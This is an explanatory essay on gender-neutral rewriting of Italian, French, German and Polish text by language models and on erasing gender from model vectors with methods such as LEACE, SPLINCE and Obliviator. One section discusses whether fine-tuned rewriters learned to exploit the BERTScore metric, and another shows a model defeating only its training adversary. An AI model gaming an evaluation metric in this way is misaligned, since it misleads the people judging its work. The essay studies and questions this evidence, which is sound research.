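The English sentence "All the senators have been informed" contains no gendered words, so a rewriter can leave it alone. In the Italian equivalent that Piergentili and colleagues discuss, "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati", five of the six words are masculine. *Tutti* (all), *i* (the) and the participles *stati* (been) and *informati* (informed) all agree with *senatori* (senators). If all the senators were women, the sentence would be "Tutte le senatrici sono state informate", and only *sono* (have) would stay the same.

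Replacing only the noun would leave four masculine words, so the rewriter needs a different sentence. Piergentili and colleagues suggest "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" ("Each member of the Senate has received the information"). *Membro* is grammatically masculine, but it applies equally to a woman. The verb is now active, and *ricevuto* (received) doesn't agree with its subject.

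The new sentence differs slightly in meaning from the old one. If "all the senators" meant the twelve on a committee, the new sentence extends the claim to the whole Senate. And a senator who hasn't opened a letter has arguably received the information in it without being informed. Rebuilding a sentence gives a rewriter many more chances to change its meaning than replacing "she" with "they" does.

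Italian grammar can also mark the writer's own gender. A man writes "Spero di essere stato chiaro" (I hope I have been clear) and a woman writes "stata chiara", so the Italian sentence contains an explicit gender cue that the English one lacks.

### Ways to avoid the masculine

*GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for gender-fair Italian, distinguishes between rewording with existing forms and inventing new gender-neutral endings. The neutral wordings in this table come from *GFG* and from the instructions that Piergentili and colleagues gave to language models.

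| Strategy | Gendered wording | Neutral wording | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | *i professori* (the professors) | *la docenza* (the teaching staff) | Individuals become a body |
| Relative clause | *i professori* | *coloro che insegnano* (those who teach) | Who is included |
| Impersonal verb | *i medici consigliano* (doctors recommend) | *si consiglia* (it is recommended) | Who is doing the recommending |
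| Passive | *gli studenti possono entrare* (students may enter) | *l'accesso è consentito* (access is permitted) | Who may enter |
| Command | *il candidato deve allegare il documento* (the candidate must attach the document) | *allega il documento* (attach the document) | Formality |
| New ending | *il professore* (the professor) | *lə professorə* | What readers infer about the writer |

Collective nouns are the riskiest of these when a sentence is about individuals. "The teaching staff (*la docenza*) opposed the reform" can be true even if several professors supported it. "Three professors objected" can't use *la docenza* at all, because the noun refers to the whole group. The word can also mean teaching as an activity, so a sentence that praises *la docenza* may seem to praise the courses.

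"Those who teach" still refers to individuals, but possibly different ones. It includes a doctoral student who runs a seminar and leaves out a professor on research leave. Piergentili's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, gives a similar example in which *degli scrittori* (of the writers) becomes *di chi scrive* (of those who write). The second phrase covers more people, since most people who write are not writers in the usual sense.

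A passive hides people's gender only if its subject is a thing. The sentence about the senators is already passive, and its participles are masculine because the senators are its subject. In "l'accesso è consentito" ("access is permitted"), the participle agrees with "access", so it doesn't reveal anyone's gender. But the sentence no longer specifies who may enter, which could matter on a laboratory door. The impersonal *si consiglia* similarly omits who is recommending, and "Doctors recommend rest" is more persuasive than "Rest is recommended".

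Some rewrites change little more than the emphasis. "I hope I have been clear on this point" becomes "Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza questo punto" (I hope I have expressed this point clearly), which describes the expression as clear rather than the speaker. Others are too vague to be useful. The thesis describes a translation in which "actors", meaning key players, became *persone* (people), which was neutral but was rated unacceptable in the evaluation.

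New endings such as the schwa (ə) change a sentence's claims least, because they keep its structure and refer to the same individuals. But people use them mostly on social media and in LGBTQIA+ communities online, and they are generally not accepted in formal writing. A referee who writes *lə professorə* may appear to be taking a political position that has nothing to do with the candidate.

Models also often apply these endings incorrectly. For *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) taught several models to use the schwa and tested them on 841 sentences. The best, a small Italian model called IT5, gave the correct new form to 67% of the words that needed one, compared with 31% for Ministral, the best model that they only prompted. One typical mistake was changing *atleta* (athlete), which already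 refers to both men and women, to *atletə*. Another was changing all the gendered words in a phrase about a German friend except *tedesca* (German, feminine), which still revealed the friend's gender.

### How well did language models neutralise Italian?

Piergentili and colleagues tested 11 general language models and Inclusively, a program built for the task. They used 750 Italian sentences from European Parliament proceedings, all with gendered wording that the English versions didn't call for. They gave each language model eight worked examples and tested it with four versions of the instructions, short or detailed and in Italian or English.

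To judge whether each result was neutral, GPT-4o listed the phrases that referred to people, labelled the gender each one conveyed, and then labelled the whole sentence. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) found in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* that labelling phrases first made all five models they tested as judges more accurate. The researchers used BERTScore to measure how well meaning was preserved, with their threshold of 0.879 for the professional range. The table shows the scores on a 100-point scale.

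| Rewriter | Sentences judged neutral | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, best instructions | 89.07% | 93.21 |
| GPT-4.1, average of four | 78.37% | 94.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, average of four | 53.37% | 89.17 |
| Qwen3 32B, average of four | 48.80% | 92.80 |
| Inclusively | 38.80% | 96.39 |
| Qwen3 4B, average of four | 23.40% | 96.97 |
| Minerva, average of four | 21.80% | 88.32 |

The 89.07% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, came from the short English instructions. With the other three versions of the instructions, it left about a quarter of the sentences gendered. Those rewrites had higher BERTScores, between 95.12 and 95.54, but that doesn't make them better. The professionals averaged 93.34, almost the same as GPT-4.1's most neutral output, so some loss of similarity is a normal result of neutralising Italian. A score far above 93 probably means that the model left many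 sentences unchanged. Qwen3 4B, which has the highest BERTScore in the table, neutralised less than a quarter of the sentences.

Nearly all the average similarity scores were above 87.9, and Piergentili and colleagues conclude that the prompted models did not add unrelated content. The averages are not quite enough to establish that, because a model that copied half the sentences exactly, scoring 100, and damaged the rest badly enough to score 80 would still average 90. Minerva, an Italian model, gives reason for caution because its average similarity was low even though it neutralised few sentences.

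The study had no human ratings of meaning. GPT-4o checked only for gendered wording, so replacing "key players" with "people" would have passed, and the BERTScore might still have been high. Since 2025, stronger models have replaced all of the ones tested, and they probably leave fewer sentences gendered. The thesis, from March 2026, reports the same experiments without adding newer models.

### Training on similar pairs

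Piergentili and colleagues also trained smaller models for the task. One reason, according to the thesis, is that the research was partly for Piazza Copernico, an Italian e-learning company that wanted a system it could run on its own computers to keep its texts private.

The only open training data consisted of 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, mostly written by a language model. Researchers had created them to train a classifier that labels one sentence at a time, so the two sentences in a pair didn't need to make the same claim. A model trained to rewrite sentences does need matching pairs, because it learns from mismatched ones that it may change the topic.

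The researchers trained six models, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on two versions of the data, one with every pair and one with only the half that had the highest BERTScores.

| | All pairs | More similar half |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 162,778 | 81,389 |
| Average BERTScore of the pairs | 0.904 | 0.970 |
| Effect on neutrality | Largest gains; four of the six models beat Llama 3.3's best result, 57.2% | Smaller gains; two models got worse |
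| BERTScore of the models' rewrites | Fell below the human range | Stayed within the human range |

According to Piergentili and colleagues, similarity was lower after training on all the pairs because the models added unrelated content when trying to neutralise the text. With prompting, the usual failure was instead that models left gendered words in place.

The filter may explain much of the smaller gain in neutrality. It kept pairs with a BERTScore of at least 0.944, but the professionals' rewrites averaged only 0.933, so it would have rejected a typical professional rewrite. The comparison is rough because the sentences differ, but the pairs it kept probably needed only small changes, and a model trained on them would have few examples of changes like turning "all the senators" into "every member of the Senate". A cut-off at 0.879, the researchers' own threshold, might have removed the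 worst mismatches and kept more of the useful restructuring.

The filtered set was also half the size. Piergentili and colleagues do not describe training on a random half of the pairs, which would have separated the effect of less data from the effect of choosing similar pairs.

### Did the models learn to exploit BERTScore?

Piergentili and colleagues offer another explanation, that models trained on the filtered pairs partly learned to produce whatever scores well on BERTScore. To test this, they scored the same rewrites with BARTScore, which uses the language model BART to estimate how probable each word of a rewrite is, given the original. If the rewrites kept the original meaning, the two scores should agree.

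The researchers used two measures of agreement. A *rank correlation* is 1 if both scores put the rewrites in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It fell from 0.907 for models trained on all the pairs to 0.679 for models trained on the similar half. The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line, rose from 0.814 to 0.914. Piergentili and colleagues take the fall in rank correlation as a sign that the models had learned to exploit BERTScore.

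They don't give the number of data points, but they can't have used just six averages, one for each model, because they report that every correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. With six points, a rank correlation of 0.679 would have a p-value of about 0.14, and getting below 0.05 would take at least nine points. They were probably comparing individual rewrites, which would give up to 4,500 points for each version of the data. With that many points, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

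A narrower range of scores is a more likely explanation. The rewrites by models trained on the similar half cluster more tightly, towards the high end of both scores, so small differences can easily change their order. A narrower range would normally lower the ordinary correlation too, but a few very bad rewrites, far below the rest on both scores, could keep it high.

Unchanged sentences could also lower the rank correlation. Every exact copy gets a BERTScore of 1, so BERTScore can't rank copies against each other, but their BARTScores still vary with how predictable the words are to BART. Models trained on the similar half neutralised less and may well have copied more. BART is also an odd choice for scoring Italian sentences a second time, because it was trained on English text.

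So the correlations are weak evidence of exploitation. They fit a simpler explanation that Piergentili and colleagues also give, that the models learned to preserve too much of the input, and the high scores on both measures support it. People could test for exploitation more directly by rating how well rewrites preserve meaning, comparing rewrites that have equal BERTScores but come from the two kinds of training. If those from the filtered models had lost more meaning, their BERTScores would be too high.

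### French, German and Polish

Researchers working on other languages have mostly checked meaning by comparing a program's output with one prepared answer.

*GeNRe*, a French system by Doyen and Todirascu (2025), replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns, so *les lecteurs* (the readers) becomes *le lectorat* (the readership). It uses a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and rules that change the articles, adjectives and verbs to match. The researchers neutralised 500 sentences from Wikipedia and the European Parliament by hand and compared each system's output with those versions, using word error rate, BLEU and the cosine similarity of sentence vectors.

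The rules had a word error rate of about 4%, compared with 12.5% for leaving every sentence unchanged. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, did about as well (4.5%) when the instructions told it which collective noun to use. When it had to choose the noun itself, its error rate was 12.3%, barely better than leaving the sentences unchanged. The similarity scores hardly reflect these differences, since the rules scored 99.05 out of 100 and the unchanged sentences 97.22.

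The rules' most common mistakes were grammatical, such as a plural verb after a singular collective noun. Claude made fewer grammatical mistakes but more mistakes of meaning, particularly without the dictionary. In a sentence about a Swedish king who owed money to the merchants (*marchands*) of Lübeck, it replaced *marchands* with *négoce*, which means trade or business rather than the people he owed.

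The rules could also change who appears responsible for an event. In one sentence, Niger's army regrets the loss of an armoured vehicle that soldiers from Niger destroyed. The rewrite replaces "soldiers" with "army", so the army regrets the loss of a vehicle it destroyed itself. The dictionary lists *armée* (army), *bataillon* (battalion), *infanterie* (infantry) and *régiment* (regiment) as replacements for "soldiers", and each would give the sentence a different meaning.

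The German system in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, by Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), names all genders instead of avoiding gender. "Die Polizisten" (the policemen) becomes "Die Polizist*innen", where the asterisk joins the masculine and feminine forms and is meant to include everyone else. The sentence still has the same people acting, and the same number of them, which avoids the problems of collective nouns.

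The researchers' training data also avoided the mismatched pairs that caused problems for the Italian models. They collected real German sentences that used such forms and translated them into English and back. In a sample of 100, this turned about 90% of the forms into ordinary masculine ones. They then inserted only those masculine words into the original sentences. The resulting pairs were nearly identical except for gender, so the researchers didn't need to filter them by similarity. The model learned to turn the masculine version back into the original human-written sentence.

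The word error rate was still 13.18%, against 20.56% for unchanged text. Amrhein and colleagues then asked 294 volunteers, recruited through groups opposed to gender discrimination, whether paragraphs were gender-fair. On a scale from 1 to 5, the originals averaged 1.79, the model's versions 2.93 and human versions 3.98. About two thirds disagreed that they would rather have an error-free text with masculine generics than one with errors in its gender-fair wording. The researchers didn't ask them whether the claims had changed, so this tolerance may not extend to errors that make a statement false.

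Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, consider fully neutral Polish largely unnatural. They trained models to make women visible in the text, using 23,532 examples of human-revised texts. Such revisions can add gender information. Polish writers sometimes describe a woman such as Ursula von der Leyen with the masculine noun *polityk* (politician), and the inclusive version uses a feminine noun. This may be more respectful and accurate, but it would not help hide a job applicant's gender.

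Wróblewska and Żuk's best model, Bielik-11B, made 56% of the required changes, and 64% of the changes it made were correct. Its BLEU score against the prepared texts was still 95.2 out of 100, because most words in a text need no change. Training on a separate, much smaller set of 1,728 translation examples lowered Bielik's best BLEU score for translating English into inclusive Polish from 43.2 to 35.0. Wróblewska and Żuk acknowledge that they did not examine whether the training harmed fluency, coherence or meaning.

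| Language | What the rewriter does | How researchers checked meaning | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Replaces people with collective nouns | Similarity to a neutral version made by hand | Wrong agreement; nouns that change who acts |
| German | Names all genders in one form | Word error rate against a prepared version | Many remaining errors; no human check of meaning |
| Polish | Uses feminine as well as masculine forms | BLEU and a similar score based on letters | Missed changes; worse translation into Polish |

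A program's gender-neutral wording can differ from a translator's and still be right, so a single prepared answer is a poor standard for judging it. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) gave three professional translators 200 sentences in each of three languages and asked them to neutralise the wording. The translators produced identical neutral wording in only 11% of cases in Spanish, 9.3% in German and 14.9% in Greek.

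The prepared translation can also be wrong. One English sentence in the collection begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". A Spanish translator avoided the masculine *los pensionistas* by writing "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" (there are pensioners who are in favour). The Spanish sentence would be true even if only a handful of pensioners agreed, so it makes a much weaker claim than the English.

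### Knowing when gender should stay

Savoldi and colleagues' dataset, *mGeNTE*, also tests whether a system keeps gender where it should. It has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half don't state anyone's gender and should be translated neutrally. The other half contain a word such as "Mr" or "she", so the translation should keep the gender.

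In one sentence of the second kind, the speaker trusts that "the Commissioner" will promise that "he" will be vigilant. The ordinary Italian phrase is *il Commissario*. The neutral alternative, *il membro della Commissione* (the member of the Commission), is longer and loses information that the speaker gave. The Spanish alternative, *la representación de la Comisión* (literally "the representation of the Commission"), is worse because it could sound as if a delegation were promising to be vigilant.

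Savoldi and colleagues asked five open models from 2024 to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The models could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate in all four languages, but did not consistently produce one.

The 750 sentences in the Italian rewriting experiment all came from the half that should become neutral, so a program that neutralised everything, including "he" for a known man, would not have been penalised for it. In the German test, Amrhein and colleagues went further and expected gender-fair forms even in sentences about real, specific people, partly because the input might have misgendered someone. That is a reasonable precaution for translation output, but in a biography it would remove a fact that the writer probably knew.

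A translator can look for clues in the English, while someone rewriting an Italian text may have only *il Commissario*, which could mean a particular man or whoever holds the office. Frenda and colleagues describe a third possibility, a masculine title for a woman, as in "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi" (the full professor Maria Rossi). Either a feminine or a neutral title would correct the mismatch, but the feminine one would make her gender clearer and the neutral one would make it less clear. The right choice depends on whether the text is meant to be accurate about her or to hide her gender, which a program can't determine from the grammar.

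Piazza Copernico wanted a tool that would point out gendered wording and suggest alternatives, leaving the decision to the writer. The writer will usually know whether *il Commissario* refers to a particular man, and can reject *la docenza* if the sentence is about three professors. But the tool must first find the gendered sentences. Piergentili reports that the most accurate detector overall, a small classifier trained for the purpose, recognised 76.7% of them, so the writer would have had no warning about nearly a quarter.

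## Does removing gender inside a model avoid the loss?

When a program rewrites a text, its mistakes appear in the version people read. *Concept erasure* leaves the text alone and removes information about one attribute from the vectors that a model computes from it. A hospital that screens applicants this way still has the original letter about the pharmacist, including "she", "lovely" and the dosage error. Only the screening program uses the altered vectors, so erasure can't add an invented wife to a letter or delete an achievement from it.

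Erasing gender from the vectors can also erase the achievement, which the program then can't use. The information limit on rewriting applies to erasure too, so hiding gender completely still means losing some information about related facts, such as military service. Erasure also doesn't stop a biased recruiter from opening the letter and seeing the pronouns.

### Removing one direction

The simplest methods assume that gender corresponds to a direction among the vectors. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough estimate of it. Let $g$ be that direction, scaled to length 1. For any other vector $x$, the product $x \cdot g$ measures how far $x$ extends along $g$, and a *projection* subtracts that part:

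$$x' = x - (x \cdot g)\,g$$

The new vector is at right angles to $g$, so $x' \cdot g = 0$.

Suppose a vector $c$ of length 1 represents military service, and its cosine similarity with $g$ is 0.6. The projection subtracts $0.6g$ from $c$, which leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. The programmer meant to remove only gender, but the projection also shortened the vector for military service by a fifth. The loss would range from nothing at a cosine of 0 to the whole vector at a cosine of 1.

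A shorter vector isn't necessarily less informative, since a program can learn to multiply it by 1.25. But an existing program built for the old vectors may no longer work. If it detects military service by taking the product with $c$, its result falls from 1 to 0.64, which may be too low for the program to detect it.

An early experiment shows what happens when a programmer removes gender from every word. For *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015), Ben Schmidt trained a model on about 14 million reviews of university teachers, giving each word one vector. He then removed the direction from "he" to "she" and the direction from "man" to "woman". The words closest to "she" had included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards the closest was "he", and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. (Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*,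 mistakenly report that jump for "he".)

Removing gender inside a model can be useful for studying how students describe their teachers. The word closest to "bossy" was originally "pushy", but with gender removed, "arrogant" and "cocky" were fairly close too. It is less useful for understanding "Maria told Daniel that she had passed". If a model treats "he" and "she" as near synonyms, it loses the clue to whether Maria or Daniel passed.

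In 2016, Bolukbasi and others removed the gender direction only from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "instructor" and "homemaker", and left it in the vector for "businesswoman". According to Sun, Gaut and colleagues, the altered vectors did as well as the originals on tests of coherence and analogies.

The same operation might help with sentiment models that score "she" and "he" differently. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) trained small networks to use BERT's vectors to rate the strength of emotions and sentiment in tweets. When sentences differed only in a name or a word like "mother", the networks consistently rated one gender higher. BERT computes new vectors at each layer, so the researchers found and removed a gender direction for each one. This greatly reduced the differences. They removed only one direction per layer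 because removing many can damage the vectors.

### Gender elsewhere in the vectors

Removing one direction does little damage partly because it can leave much of the gender information behind. Sun, Gaut and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that words with similar gender associations still clustered together after this kind of projection. For example, "receptionist" might no longer point towards "she", but if its nearest neighbours are still "nurse" and "hairdresser", a classifier can infer the association from them.

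In Italian, *viaggio* (journey) is masculine and *gita* (trip) is feminine, so they appear with different forms of the same adjectives, and a model learns less similar vectors for them. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) measured this effect in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, using pairs of nouns for things. Pairs with the same grammatical gender had an average cosine similarity of 0.442, compared with 0.385 for pairs with different genders. The gap was 0.057, versus 0.009 for the English translations of the same pairs. The researchers then removed the gender direction from every noun's vector. Each noun's position along that direction became exactly zero, but the gap only narrowed to 0.049.

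Changing the text before training worked. The researchers put the words around each noun into a single gender, so that *viaggio* and *gita* both appeared with masculine adjectives, and trained the vectors again. For each pair of nouns, they checked how far down one came in the list of words closest to the other. Among the pairs that people rate as most similar, different-gender pairs originally ranked about 8,000 places lower than same-gender pairs, but only about 1,800 places lower after the change. The new vectors were also better in general, which makes sense because the grammatical gender of a word like *viaggio* ("journey") isn't part of its meaning.

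This method also rewrites the text, but in a copy that no person has to read. It took considerable care, because small gaps in the grammar software, such as failing to link *delle* with *dei* (both "of the"), left gender information in the text.

### An opponent that is too easy to fool

A programmer can also train a model to produce vectors from which gender is hard to predict, without choosing a direction in advance. In *adversarial training*, one part of the model turns each text into a vector, a second part uses the vector for the main task, and a third, the adversary, learns to predict gender from it. Training adjusts the first part to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate.

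Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes gender from a model's vectors. The model's main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. The tweets were balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time, both on this task and on the writer's gender. After training the model, they trained a new classifier to guess gender from its vectors.

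| Training | Main task | Gender guessed by a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 77.5% | 60.1% |
| One adversary | 75.6% | 58.5% |
| One adversary with 1.5 times the weight | 75.6% | 54.9% |
| Five adversaries | 74.3% | 54.1% |

With one adversary of ordinary weight, the adversary guessed gender correctly only about 50% of the time, but a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same tweets, was right 58.5% of the time. The model had apparently learned to defeat only that particular adversary, whose accuracy during training therefore overstated how much gender information had been removed. Accuracy on the main task fell by 1.9 percentage points, while accuracy at guessing gender fell by only 1.6.

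Giving the adversary more weight removed more gender information without further hurting task performance, so the first result was a poor trade-off. But the improvement was erratic. With twice the weight, the new classifier scored 7.2 points below chance, which reveals as much about gender as scoring 7.2 points above it. No setting removed gender completely, which may help explain why adversarial training left gender so easy to guess in He and colleagues' reference letters.

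### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, guarantees that *linear* classifiers can't predict gender from the vectors, without using an opponent. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. As Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, such classifiers can't predict gender if the vectors have zero *covariance* with it. For two genders, this means the men's average vector and the women's average vector are the same.

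Many transformations achieve this, including one that turns every vector into zeros. LEACE picks the one that changes the vectors least. If $P$ is the matrix that transforms them and $\Sigma_{xz}$ is their covariance with gender, LEACE solves

$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Px - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0$$

LEACE's solution is a formula, so it doesn't require training or trusting an adversary. In effect, LEACE replaces each vector's position along the gender direction with the best linear estimate from the rest of the vector.

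The smallest change isn't always the least harmful one, because it may fall on the fact that a screening program needs. Holstege and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the vectors' covariance with a chosen task must stay exactly as it was:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

They called this method SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE. In the military example, it would leave $c$ unchanged, so an existing program would still get 1 instead of 0.64. The covariance has to keep its direction as well as its size. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the size is a weaker condition. A program that looks for military service along $c$ would miss it if it lay along a different direction.

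SPLINCE loses the same information as LEACE. Both discard the same part of the vector and fill the gap using only what is left. Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained on the altered vectors, with no penalty on large weights, makes exactly the same predictions under either method. Simpler projections that remove the same directions also lead to those predictions, because the information lost depends only on which directions are removed.

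The choice matters when nobody retrains the program, which is normal for a large language model, and it can also matter when training penalises large weights. In the example, a new classifier needs a weight of 1.25 to make up for the shortened vector, and the penalty discourages that. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better in these settings than LEACE and another projection, both on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies and on WinoBias, a test of how models match pronouns to occupations.

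SPLINCE can't preserve a fact that lies along the same direction as gender. It also protects only what someone has labelled. If the label is occupation, the vectors will still show that the candidate is a pharmacist, but SPLINCE doesn't specifically protect the fact that she found the dosage error.

### Gender that linear classifiers miss

Men's and women's vectors can have the same average and still differ greatly. Suppose one entry of the vector is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from that entry, but a classifier that checks whether the entry is 0 identifies everyone's gender.

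Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) show in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this happens in practice. Several earlier methods tried to remove such patterns too, but a suitable classifier could still partly recover the attribute. In the vectors for De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, men and women in the same profession remained distinguishable.

Their own method, Obliviator, works in small steps:

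1. It trains a network to transform the vectors so that they depend less on gender. The measure of dependence is zero only if the vectors and gender are completely unrelated, so it covers more than averages.
2. The same training rewards the network for keeping information about the main task and about the original vectors.
3. The program rearranges the result to make the task information easier to find, without making gender easier to find.
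4. It repeats the process on the new vectors.

Removing gender information gradually also lets the researchers plot how much task accuracy falls with each further reduction. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator kept more task accuracy than the other methods at every level of erasure they compared. The loss was smaller with more capable language models, whose vectors already separated gender from task information more clearly.

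That is encouraging, but better models can remove only the avoidable part of the loss. The rest depends on how closely gender and profession are linked among the people described. Akbari and colleagues present it as a success that men and women overlap within each profession while the professions remain separate. But most of the surgeons in this collection are men, so Obliviator could not hide gender completely without making surgeons harder to recognise.

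### Separating grammar from meaning

Some gender information should stay in the model. A translation program needs the information that the Spanish word *actriz* means a female actor, but the feminine gender of *luna* (moon) is only grammatical and doesn't describe the moon. Working on English, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to remove stereotyped associations from a model's vectors while keeping factual gender.

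Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to remove only grammatical gender in Spanish and French. They collected almost 6,000 nouns for things in each language and estimated the direction that separates the masculine nouns from the feminine ones. They removed it from those nouns and from 100 pairs of occupation words per language, such as *profesor* and *profesora* (teacher). They then measured the average gap between masculine and feminine words before and after. Ideally, the gap would close for the things and stay open for the people:

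$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between nouns after}}{\text{gap between nouns before}} \qquad P = \frac{\text{gap between occupations after}}{\text{gap between occupations before}}$$

They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which, like a geometric mean, is low if either score is low.

| How the direction was estimated | Noun gap removed ($R$) | Occupation gap kept ($P$) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
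| Difference between the two averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

The simplest method, subtracting the average feminine noun from the average masculine one, did best overall. The other two are based on a boundary between the groups, which Xiao and Li suggest makes them more sensitive to noise. Linear discriminant analysis preserved more of the occupation gap than the other methods, but mainly because it removed so little.

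Two versions of a method can have similar combined scores but quite different results. With the French model CamemBERT, the standard version removed 98.9% of the noun gap and kept 78.4% of the occupation gap. A version that gave less weight to nouns with gendered associations removed 90.0% and kept 85.1%. Their combined scores, calculated as harmonic means, were 0.875 and 0.874, but a translator would probably prefer the second version.

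The paper describes the measurement in two incompatible ways. In the first, the researchers measure the gaps along the direction they have just removed, so the gap for every occupation pair would be zero. In the second, they use a separate direction based on the meaning of words for men and women. The published scores make sense only under the second description.

Keeping 82% of the gap doesn't mean losing 18% of the meaning, because *profesor* and *profesora* differ in grammar as well as in the gender of the person, and Xiao and Li wanted to remove the grammatical difference. The noun score may also be too optimistic, because it covers only one direction, and the Italian nouns kept their similarities even after a projection had set their gender component to zero. All four models were several years old by 2026, so newer ones may separate grammar and meaning differently.

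### Switching off neurons

A change inside a model can reach readers after all if the model writes text. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) describes changing two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, while they rewrote sentences. The researchers first recorded how strongly each *neuron*, a single unit inside the model, responded to feminine, masculine and neutral sentences, and picked out those that responded clearly more strongly to one kind. To get a neutral sentence, they asked the model for one and switched off the feminine and masculine neurons while it wrote. They did the equivalent for feminine and masculine sentences.

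Two annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which sentence, judged 200 outputs from each.

| Share of outputs judged successful | Instructions only | Neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall idea kept, annotator 1 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Overall idea kept, annotator 2 | 93.4% | 85.9% |
| Right gender expressed, annotator 1 | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Right gender expressed, annotator 2 | 86.9% | 94.4% |

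Both annotators thought that switching off neurons made the model better at producing the requested gender, but they disagreed about whether the outputs kept their meaning. You and colleagues average the two annotators' judgments and report a small drop of 2.75 percentage points, which obscures this disagreement. The first annotator rejected none of the outputs. If the second was right, the loss of meaning roughly doubled, from 6.6% of outputs to 14.1%.

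The guidelines were lenient enough to make the first annotator's perfect score possible. They told annotators to accept minor additions and omissions if the core meaning was the same. In their example, one sentence says that a seminar inspired a woman and gave her the confidence to move forward, and the other is "She felt motivated after the woman-to-woman seminar". The guidelines count these as conveying the same idea because both describe a positive effect of the seminar. But compared with the first sentence, the second leaves out confidence and adds that the seminar was woman-to-woman. A strict annotator could reasonably reject either sentence as a rewrite of the other.

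Some of the published outputs change more than the requested gender. When the target was masculine, a sentence about a chairwoman announcing her decision became "The man communicated his decision to the board", which no longer identifies the person as the chair. When the target was feminine, a child rescued by a fireman became a girl, although the original called the child "him".

Neutral rewriting may have gained least from switching off neurons. On one of the two test sets, Qwen used slightly more neutral words and Llama slightly fewer, and on the other almost nothing changed. The human ratings combine all three targets, so they don't show whether neutral sentences kept their meaning. In one published example, the model given only the instructions wrote "The firefighter rescued the child and carried them to safety", a good neutral version. With the neurons switched off, it wrote "The firefighter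 rescued the child escape and ensured their safety", which is ungrammatical and omits that the firefighter carried the child.
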